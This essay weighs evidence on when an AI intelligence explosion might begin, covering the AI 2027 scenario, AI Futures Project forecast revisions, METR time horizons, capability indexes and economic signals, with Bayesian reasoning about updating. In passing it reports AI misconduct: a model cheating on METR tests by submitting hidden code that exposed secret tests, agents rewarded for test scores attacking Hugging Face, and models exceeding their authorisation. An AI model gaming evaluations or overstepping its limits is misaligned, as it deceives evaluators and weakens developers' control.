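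Cotra's median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to set off the rest. The two anchors differ by 17 orders of magnitude, so her forecast depended heavily on how much weight she gave each. Like Moravec's forecast, her method assumes that people will know how to build the AI once they have enough computing power. The 2040 date has not yet passed, but she no longer relies on it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying that some recent evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

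### AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes an intelligence explosion month by month. In the summary given by Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually until 2027, when they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, while the United States and China race each other.

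People took *AI 2027* seriously partly because its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. The blog Astral Codex Ten considers the earlier scenario a reasonable history of the following four years, but the blogger helped write *AI 2027* and so is not a neutral judge. Kokotajlo expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which had not happened by 2025.

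*AI 2027* described something close to its authors' single most likely timing rather than a median forecast, and some of them had later medians. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot, because AI can arrive only slightly earlier than the most likely year but many decades later. A blogger called titotal criticised the model behind the dates and advised readers to prefer plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project answered in its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that it had never asked anyone to trust the model completely, and that a model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone.

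The early predictions did fairly well. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, found in September 2025 that progress was about a month behind the scenario, though it noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 and concluded that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. If progress continued at that rate, an event the scenario placed in April 2027 would happen around May 2028.

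The 65% is an average of very different results. The blog Second Thoughts points out that it mainly reflects benchmark scores and data centre construction. Revenue at the leading AI companies was at 80% of the prediction, and one of the scenario's authors later replied that it had since overtaken the prediction. AI's contribution to researchers' productivity, the most important quantity for an intelligence explosion and the hardest to measure, was at only 17%. *AI 2027* was written before METR published its trial in which AI slowed programmers down, as the scenario's authors explained in the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog.

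### Later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) introduced a model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, largely because the project now assumed that AI would speed up research less before then.

The next revisions moved the forecasts earlier. They concern the "automated coder", AI so good that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, his median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The three also judged that the world was moving 70–90%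 as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted.

Earlier versions of the new model relied on METR's time horizons, but nobody knew what length of task would correspond to an automated coder. The August update added a method based on coding uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

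The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. But the surveys might exaggerate the gains, and two researchers whose judgement Kokotajlo respects thought the uplift was growing more slowly. A third method used AI companies' revenue, and all three gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging.

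### The update of 10 November 2026

Five days after METR reported on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's estimates to mean that progress at Anthropic is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. That speed-up also put Anthropic about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, though only months earlier the same group had estimated that researchers' uplift was far behind it. AI's contribution may have grown very quickly in 2026, or one of the two measurements may be badly wrong.

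The new forecast is of when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. Lifland and colleagues define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. All the authors now expect it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks before 2028.

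They reached these dates by several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, using only simulations that match METR's 1.7 | February 2027 |
| AI's "research taste" keeps improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift rises by a growing factor with each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
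| The share of Anthropic's R&D at each level of automation follows its recent trend | Late 2027 |
| The uplift that Anthropic's staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The second method assumes that AI's judgement of research ideas keeps improving only at its recent speed, and still gives 2027. Lifland and colleagues think the last method may be too cautious because the uplift could grow faster than exponentially, but they also say staff may exaggerate the uplift.

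These methods are only partly independent, because most of them use METR's report or Anthropic's own figures. If Anthropic's progress has been less unusual than it looks, most of the dates would move later.

The first row also depends on a questionable step. It uses only the full model's simulations in which the speed-up matches METR's estimate for November 2026. In Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4% of simulations reach a speed-up that large. An observation this surprising is a sign that the model is wrong, and selecting a few of its simulations would not fix it, though discarding the others makes sense if the model is sound and something unlikely has happened. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the dates later, because in most of the simulations that reached 1.7 in November, the speed-up was growing faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 between those months.

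Lifland and colleagues examined several explanations for their model's failure, including wrong parameters and assumptions, but could not reach strong conclusions. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to undermine the main result.

Others were surprised too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz.

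### Objections to the new dates

Karthik Tadepalli, who had largely confirmed METR's estimate, soon became less comfortable with his conclusion. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that people changed their forecasts too quickly. METR studied whether AI is taking over AI research. It did not study whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else, which might require data that nobody has collected. METR's report therefore gives people who already doubted this second step no reason to change their minds. The objection applies to the forecast of AI that beats experts in every field, not to the date for a superhuman AI researcher.

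His next objection does affect that date. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the main cause of the acceleration, but it did not rule out faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the usual growth of experimental computing power would make progress 1.24 times as fast, even with no extra help from AI.

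Tadepalli also doubts the large uplifts that Anthropic's staff report. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's staff or 30% of its computing power to keep the newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.10 to 1.12.

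That conversion probably understates AI's contribution because GPT-5.2 was already useful, and Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher. If the two effects multiply, progress is about 1.4 times as fast (1.24 × 1.12). This matches Toby Ord's estimate for Anthropic but is well below the doubling METR estimated, so Tadepalli's figures can account for the whole acceleration only if METR overestimated it.

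Evidence from other companies also points to a slower pace. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI published richer data than Anthropic in November and found that its models' rate of improvement had increased only slightly on a measure similar to METR's. Google DeepMind, which many people had dismissed, caught up in public benchmarks with its newest Gemini models. Tadepalli argues that this would have been hard if AI's help with research were decisive, since DeepMind was thought to have weaker internal models. One company could still accelerate before the others, which would be enough for the forecast to hold.

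In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at "not so far under 50%". He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility. He also thinks many who changed their forecasts in November should have done so months earlier.

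### Fast benchmarks, slower effects

Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. The tournament's participants predicted benchmark scores that were too low, and the researchers surveyed in 2023 may have dated AI's achievements in mathematics decades too late. Specialists have made the same mistake more recently. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its author had expected AI to manage software tasks about four times as long as METR's test suggested, provided the results were easy and cheap to check. The actual factor seemed to be about 20.

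Predictions about AI's effects in the world have more often been too early. *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI would help researchers in 2025, and the wave of propaganda that Kokotajlo predicted did not appear on time. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* cites Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, which was wrong on any ordinary reading.

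Naam finds the same gap in data on work inside AI companies. After his adjustments, the tasks that AI completes 80% of the time would take a person about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. He calculates that *AI 2027* overestimated the length of real tasks that AI could complete this reliably by a factor of more than 100. However, *AI 2027* based its figures on tasks like METR's and had warned that real work might differ. If task length doubled every four months, AI would make up a hundredfold error in a little over two years, but the growth that Naam found at OpenAI was much slower.

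There are exceptions to the pattern. AI companies' revenue, which is an effect in the world, exceeded the prediction in *AI 2027*. If METR is right, AI's contribution to research at Anthropic has too.

The timing of the scoring also distorts the comparison. If researchers predict that AI will solve a problem in 2050, the only error anyone can find before then is that their date was too late. If an executive predicts that AI will surpass everyone by 2025, people can record a miss as soon as that year ends. Early scoring therefore makes long forecasts look too slow and short ones too fast, even when forecasters are equally likely to err in either direction. The tournament's benchmark questions had fixed deadlines, which avoids this problem, so they are the best evidence that forecasters underestimated AI.

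No modern forecast of an intelligence explosion or a loss of control has come due yet, and some can never be scored. Lifland wrote in November that he was "very worried" that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within three to twelve months. He gave no probability, and Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee complaining that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others to mean something much milder. A company's prediction can be nearly as hard to judge. Anthropic had said it expected "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to work out a definition precise enough to test before arguing that the prediction would probably fail.

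The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is more clearly defined and has a deadline about a year away. But it applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. If companies or governments do, and no such system exists by the end of 2027, nobody will know whether the forecast would have come true without the slowdown.

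## Which evidence should change confidence in a date

An observation supports a predicted date only if it is more likely when the date is right than when the date is wrong. Statisticians call the ratio of these two probabilities the likelihood ratio. An observation that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change confidence in the date, however dramatic it is.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that an intelligence explosion will begin before the end of 2028. Their odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. They then learn that an index of AI capability has started to rise twice as fast. They think this had a 50% chance of happening if an explosion will begin by then, and a 10% chance otherwise, so the likelihood ratio is 5. Multiplying the odds by 5 gives 2.14, which is a probability of 68%.

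Now suppose there is an even chance that the index is flawed, and that a flawed index would show a doubling 30% of the time whether or not an explosion is close. The chance of a reported doubling is then 40% if an explosion is close and 20% if it is not. The ratio falls to 2 and the probability to 46%, so doubt about the measurement removes more than half of the increase in probability.

The same person also has to lower their confidence if the doubling never comes. With a reliable index, the chance of seeing no doubling is 50% if an explosion is close and 90% otherwise, so its absence lowers the probability of a close explosion from 30% to 19%. Anyone who would treat a result as support for an early date has to treat its absence as some evidence against that date.

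### Task time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of AI progress. METR gives a model many software tasks and fits a curve to its success rates by task length, measured in human working time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If an intelligence explosion were approaching, each doubling of the horizon should take less time than the one before, whereas under steady exponential progress the doubling time should stay the same.

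| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

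The first five rows come from an update that METR (2026) published in January, before it corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent values by up to a fifth. In that update, the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. This looks like acceleration, but the result depends on the tasks, since METR's older task set gave 109 days for the period since 2024.

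METR published a further update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months (about 110 days). Because the task sets differ, the change from 89 days does not show a slowdown. But the series gives little sign that doublings have become shorter since 2024, as one would expect from steady progress at the faster pace that began then.

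The older set of tasks could not have revealed a recent acceleration. METR's method needs tasks that a model fails, because the failures fix the upper limit of its ability. Timothy Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 has such a wide interval, from 5 to 66 hours, because it solved some of the hardest tasks. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the current pace. David Rein of METR called the result "extremely noisy", and METR now warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with that set. The human times are also uncertain. As of January, METR had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

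Cheating also adds error to the measured horizon. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model submitted hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating runs, so a longer horizon could partly reflect more cheating.

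Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace workers, because the tasks are contrived and the human times came from a small, biased sample of people. The sampling problem affects the level of the time horizons more than their trend. If everyone in the sample were half as fast as typical engineers, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be unchanged. The trend would be wrong only if the error were larger for long tasks than for short ones, which is possible because few of the long tasks have measured times.

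### Public and internal versions of the capability index

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, steady progress adds the same number of points each year. If an explosion were approaching, the yearly gains should keep growing. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 (March 2023) at about 126, o1 (December 2024) at about 142 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at about 150. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Epoch estimates that scores have risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, faster than before, but the public scores do not show a second acceleration.

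Claude Mythos looked like an acceleration in the spring. Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos represented about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own version of the index. But an outside conversion to Epoch's scale put it at about 161, close to the public trend. Growth of 14 points a year from there gives about 167 by early September, and Astra scored 166.

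The internal figures differ. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch's figure of 14 points a year.

Todd's best guess is that the gap arises because Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, whereas mathematics has more influence on the top of Epoch's. The mix of tasks can change which model leads. Astra scores 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. The gap could also arise because Epoch's trend follows the best model from any company, and the scores of a company that is catching up rise faster than the best score overall.

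Delays before release can also hide an acceleration. If a company's internal progress became a third faster for a year, while the delay between finishing a model and releasing it grew from two months to five, the public would see only nine months of internal work in that year. Those nine months would bring as much progress as a year at the old pace, so the public trend would not change. A steady public index is therefore only weak evidence against an acceleration inside one company, though it is better evidence against one that has already spread across the industry.

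### Saturated benchmarks and ordinary work

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum for it to tell them apart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. Such results attract a lot of attention but have a likelihood ratio near 1, because any fixed test eventually saturates if AI keeps improving. Only the time a test takes to saturate is evidence of how fast AI is improving. A test that spans 14 points on Epoch's index would last a year at the present pace and six months at twice that pace. However, the time to saturation also depends on how hard the designers made the test.

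A benchmark score can depend as much on the test set-up as on the model. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI into an unfamiliar, game-like environment without instructions. Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, but 62.7% on the standard version, where it could not (Business Standard, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*). Comparing an older model's standard score with Astra's 99.9% would greatly overstate progress.

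Results on ordinary work point towards later dates. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of its index. Faisal reports that METR's November update also found that AI does worse than people on work that requires judgement. If AI were going to take over research within a year, we might expect it to be close to such a standard by now. But a list of failures does not show how far the models fell short or how quickly the gap is closing, so this evidence counts only moderately against 2027.

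### Acceleration inside the companies

If the feedback loop were becoming self-sustaining, AI's contribution would keep growing from one measurement to the next while people's share of the work shrank. The pace would now level off if better tools had raised it only once. METR's doubling at Anthropic is the strongest piece of evidence for early dates because few forecasters expected it, but either explanation could account for a single doubling.

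The estimate is also less certain than its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 suggests, because METR had to assume how the difficulty of test questions is distributed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A figure of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. A reader who takes that possibility seriously is like the person in the invented example whose index might be flawed.

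OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports fast but uneven growth in what agents can do. From March to October, the share of research tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warns that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, which would make the trend hard to interpret.

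OpenAI's researchers also said that the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came mostly from people. One specialist credited an agent with important ideas. Another thought he was still better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last. Most of this evidence fits both steady progress and an early stage of a feedback loop, so it should move a date only a little.

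A measure that does not depend on graded tasks would help. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a newly trained model predicts text it has not seen. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes the company's chart, which shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, and then a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. Models improved greatly during those three years through later stages of training, which perplexity leaves out. Ord also suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it.

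### Revenue, chip prices and the wider economy

A software-driven intelligence explosion could begin inside a few companies before it changed anything in shops or factories. A normal-looking economy is therefore weak evidence against an early date, and the first economic signs should appear close to the AI industry.

Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because companies find it hard to game. By his count, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But combined revenue can accelerate even when no single company's growth does. In a hypothetical example, one company starts with revenue of 90 and triples it every year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold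 in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up a larger share each year. Todd thinks something like this happened as Anthropic caught up with OpenAI.

He also watches the price of computing power. Renting one Nvidia H100 chip cost about $2 an hour when he wrote, and he estimates that it could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If AI could do the work of office staff who earn $50 an hour, companies would bid the price far above $2. Prices had been falling by about 30% a year, then rose by 30% within four months. A temporary chip shortage would also raise prices, so only a long rise that continued while factories delivered many more chips would have a high likelihood ratio.

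Figures for whole economies change more slowly. World output has grown by about 3% a year for decades. A jump to 10% or more would be strong evidence of a broad explosion, but it would probably come too late to be a warning. Productivity is harder to interpret. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year between 2005 and 2019 and by between 2% and 3% in 2024. An increase of this size is far too small to suggest an explosion, and it could come from AI, new businesses or ordinary ups and downs.

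Interest rates could react earlier because they depend on what people expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2023) that people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or to die soon, so lenders would demand a higher return in either case. In a simple textbook model, the interest rate after inflation equals people's impatience plus the growth they expect. If impatience is 1%, raising expected growth from 2% to 10% raises the rate from 3% to 11%.

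Ten-year American government bonds paid about 2% above inflation in 2024 and 2025, so investors were not expecting explosive growth. Their expectations are evidence about the date only to the extent that they had thought about AI and judged it well. A rise in rates would also be ambiguous, because rates go up when governments borrow more, central banks fight inflation or companies borrow to build data centres.

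### Who produces the evidence

Much of this evidence comes from people with something to gain. A company about to sell shares benefits if investors believe its models are improving quickly, but it may prefer to report a slower pace if a fast one would trigger costly safety measures. Readers therefore cannot correct for self-interest by always adjusting a company's figures in the same direction. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up below a factor of 2, but Brinsa reports that the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

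Outside evaluators depend on the companies as well. METR gets free access to models, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. This could make METR's public statements milder than its opinions.

Anthropic would want to hide research secrets whether AI had sped up its work by a factor of 1.3 or 3, so the redactions themselves have a likelihood ratio near 1. Because of the redactions, readers have to decide how far to trust METR's word. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes their word more credible, because people examine evidence less critically when it confirms what they already believe. But the investigation covers only one company.

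Forecasters also read one another, so their reports may not be independent evidence. Suppose five people report evidence for an early date, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If they worked independently, the ratios multiply to 32, and a 30% probability becomes 93%. If four of them relied on the fifth, the combined ratio is still 2, and the probability becomes 46%. The AI Futures Project has called METR's chart the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, and its office is one floor above METR's, as The Indian Express reports in *How do you measure an AI boom?*. There is nothing improper about that, but when the project changed its forecasts after METR's report, it mostly passed on METR's evidence. Someone who had already updated on the report should hardly update again.

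### Failed dates

Failed dates are poor evidence about when superhuman AI will arrive, but better evidence about the methods that produced them. In a hypothetical example, a forecaster uses a method to predict that superhuman AI will arrive within a particular five-year window. The prediction has an 80% chance of being right if the method is sound and a 10% chance if it is worthless. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the method is sound should lower that to about 18% if the window passes without superhuman AI. If the forecaster then uses the same method to predict a new window, that person should give the new prediction about a 23% chance of being right, compared with 45% for the first.

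Some of the probability taken from the window may go to earlier years. The discount also applies mainly to forecasts that use the same method as the failed ones. The failure of dates based on the brain's computing power should lower confidence in forecasts that still extrapolate hardware, but it should have little effect on confidence in a forecast based on how much research AI does.

### Revised dates

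A well-calibrated forecaster cannot predict the direction of their next revision. Someone who expects to choose an earlier date next year already has a reason to choose one now. Many revisions in the same direction therefore suggest that the forecaster is reacting too slowly or has kept a faulty assumption.

Dates can drift later without any such fault. If AI has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, the median date is always about 14 years away, so it moves a year later for every year in which AI doesn't arrive. It is fairer to track the probability that AI arrives before a fixed deadline. That probability falls slightly in each year without AI, but the chance that AI arrives and raises it to 100% balances the decline, so on average it should not change.

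The passage of time cannot explain repeated moves towards earlier dates. The median in AI Impacts' surveys moved earlier three times in a row, by 19 years in total. Individual forecasters have also moved their dates earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR employee writes that the software engineering predictions they made for 2026 on 14 January already felt much too conservative about a month later. The "again" in the title suggests a pattern, and a forecaster with this record should probably move their dates earlier by more than the latest evidence alone seems to require. But the misses are not independent, and if they all came from underestimating language models, they are closer to one error than to several.

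A single large revision does not necessarily show poor judgement. In the first example, the person who went from 30% to 68% had a 22% chance of seeing the doubling and a 78% chance of not seeing it, in which case their estimate would have fallen to 19%. Weighted by their chances, the two possible estimates average 30%, so the original estimate was consistent with the large change that followed. The AI Futures Project's revision in November 2026 could be justified in the same way if METR's measurement holds up. A year before that, the project had moved its dates later, which a forecaster with a fixed bias towards ever earlier dates would not have done.

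### Timing and control

The attack on Hugging Face by agents rewarded for test scores should change confidence in a date only slightly. It shows skill at hacking and cooperation, but it could have happened whether an intelligence explosion was two years away or twenty. It is mainly evidence against developers' ability to control what they build.

Reassuring results are the same kind of evidence. After the attack, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it exceeds its authorisation. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in the public product, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is some evidence that training can correct the fault, but it is limited because OpenAI designed the test itself and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for not reliably staying within its limits.

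The two kinds of evidence affect each other indirectly. An incident can delay an explosion if it leads companies to pause, as happened in the summer. Earlier dates also raise the probability of losing control by a deadline, even without new evidence about AI's behaviour. If someone thinks an explosion would have a 20% chance of leading to a loss of control, raising their probability of an explosion before the end of 2028 from 30% to 68% raises their probability of losing control through one by then from 6% to about 14%.

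### Markers to fix in advance

People can interpret almost any result as support for what they already thought. This is harder if they write down beforehand which results would raise or lower their confidence. Todd did this in spring 2026, listing what he would watch over the next three months, including whether the next large models scored above the trend and whether chip prices kept rising.

These are possible markers for the end of 2027. The thresholds are judgements, and a result between the two columns should leave a predicted date roughly unchanged.

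| Observation | Towards earlier dates | Towards later dates |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rate of improvement, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | 3 times or more | Below 1.5 times |
| Outside review of a second leading company, with access like METR's | Pace has at least doubled, mainly because of AI | Little or no acceleration |
| Doubling time of METR's horizons, on tasks with measured human times | Under 2 months | Over 6 months |
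| Epoch's test of ordinary work | Several models meet the employee standard | No model meets it |
| Main ideas behind a new leading model | Researchers credit AI with most of them | Researchers credit people with nearly all of them |
| Rental price of a given chip | Still rising despite a much larger supply | Falling by about 30% a year again |

The first marker matters most for step 3 of the chain, because a speed-up that has grown from 2 to 3 is much more likely if the loop feeds on itself than if better tools raised the pace once. Evidence from a second company would show whether Anthropic is a special case. Forecasters already disagree about the third marker. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that horizons would probably return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer rapidly increase the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement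 learning. This had not happened by November 2026, but the prediction also covers 2027.

A deliberate slowdown would interfere with nearly all of these markers. If restraint slowed growth, a later date would be justified for as long as the restraint lasted, but the slower growth would not show that an explosion is hard to start.
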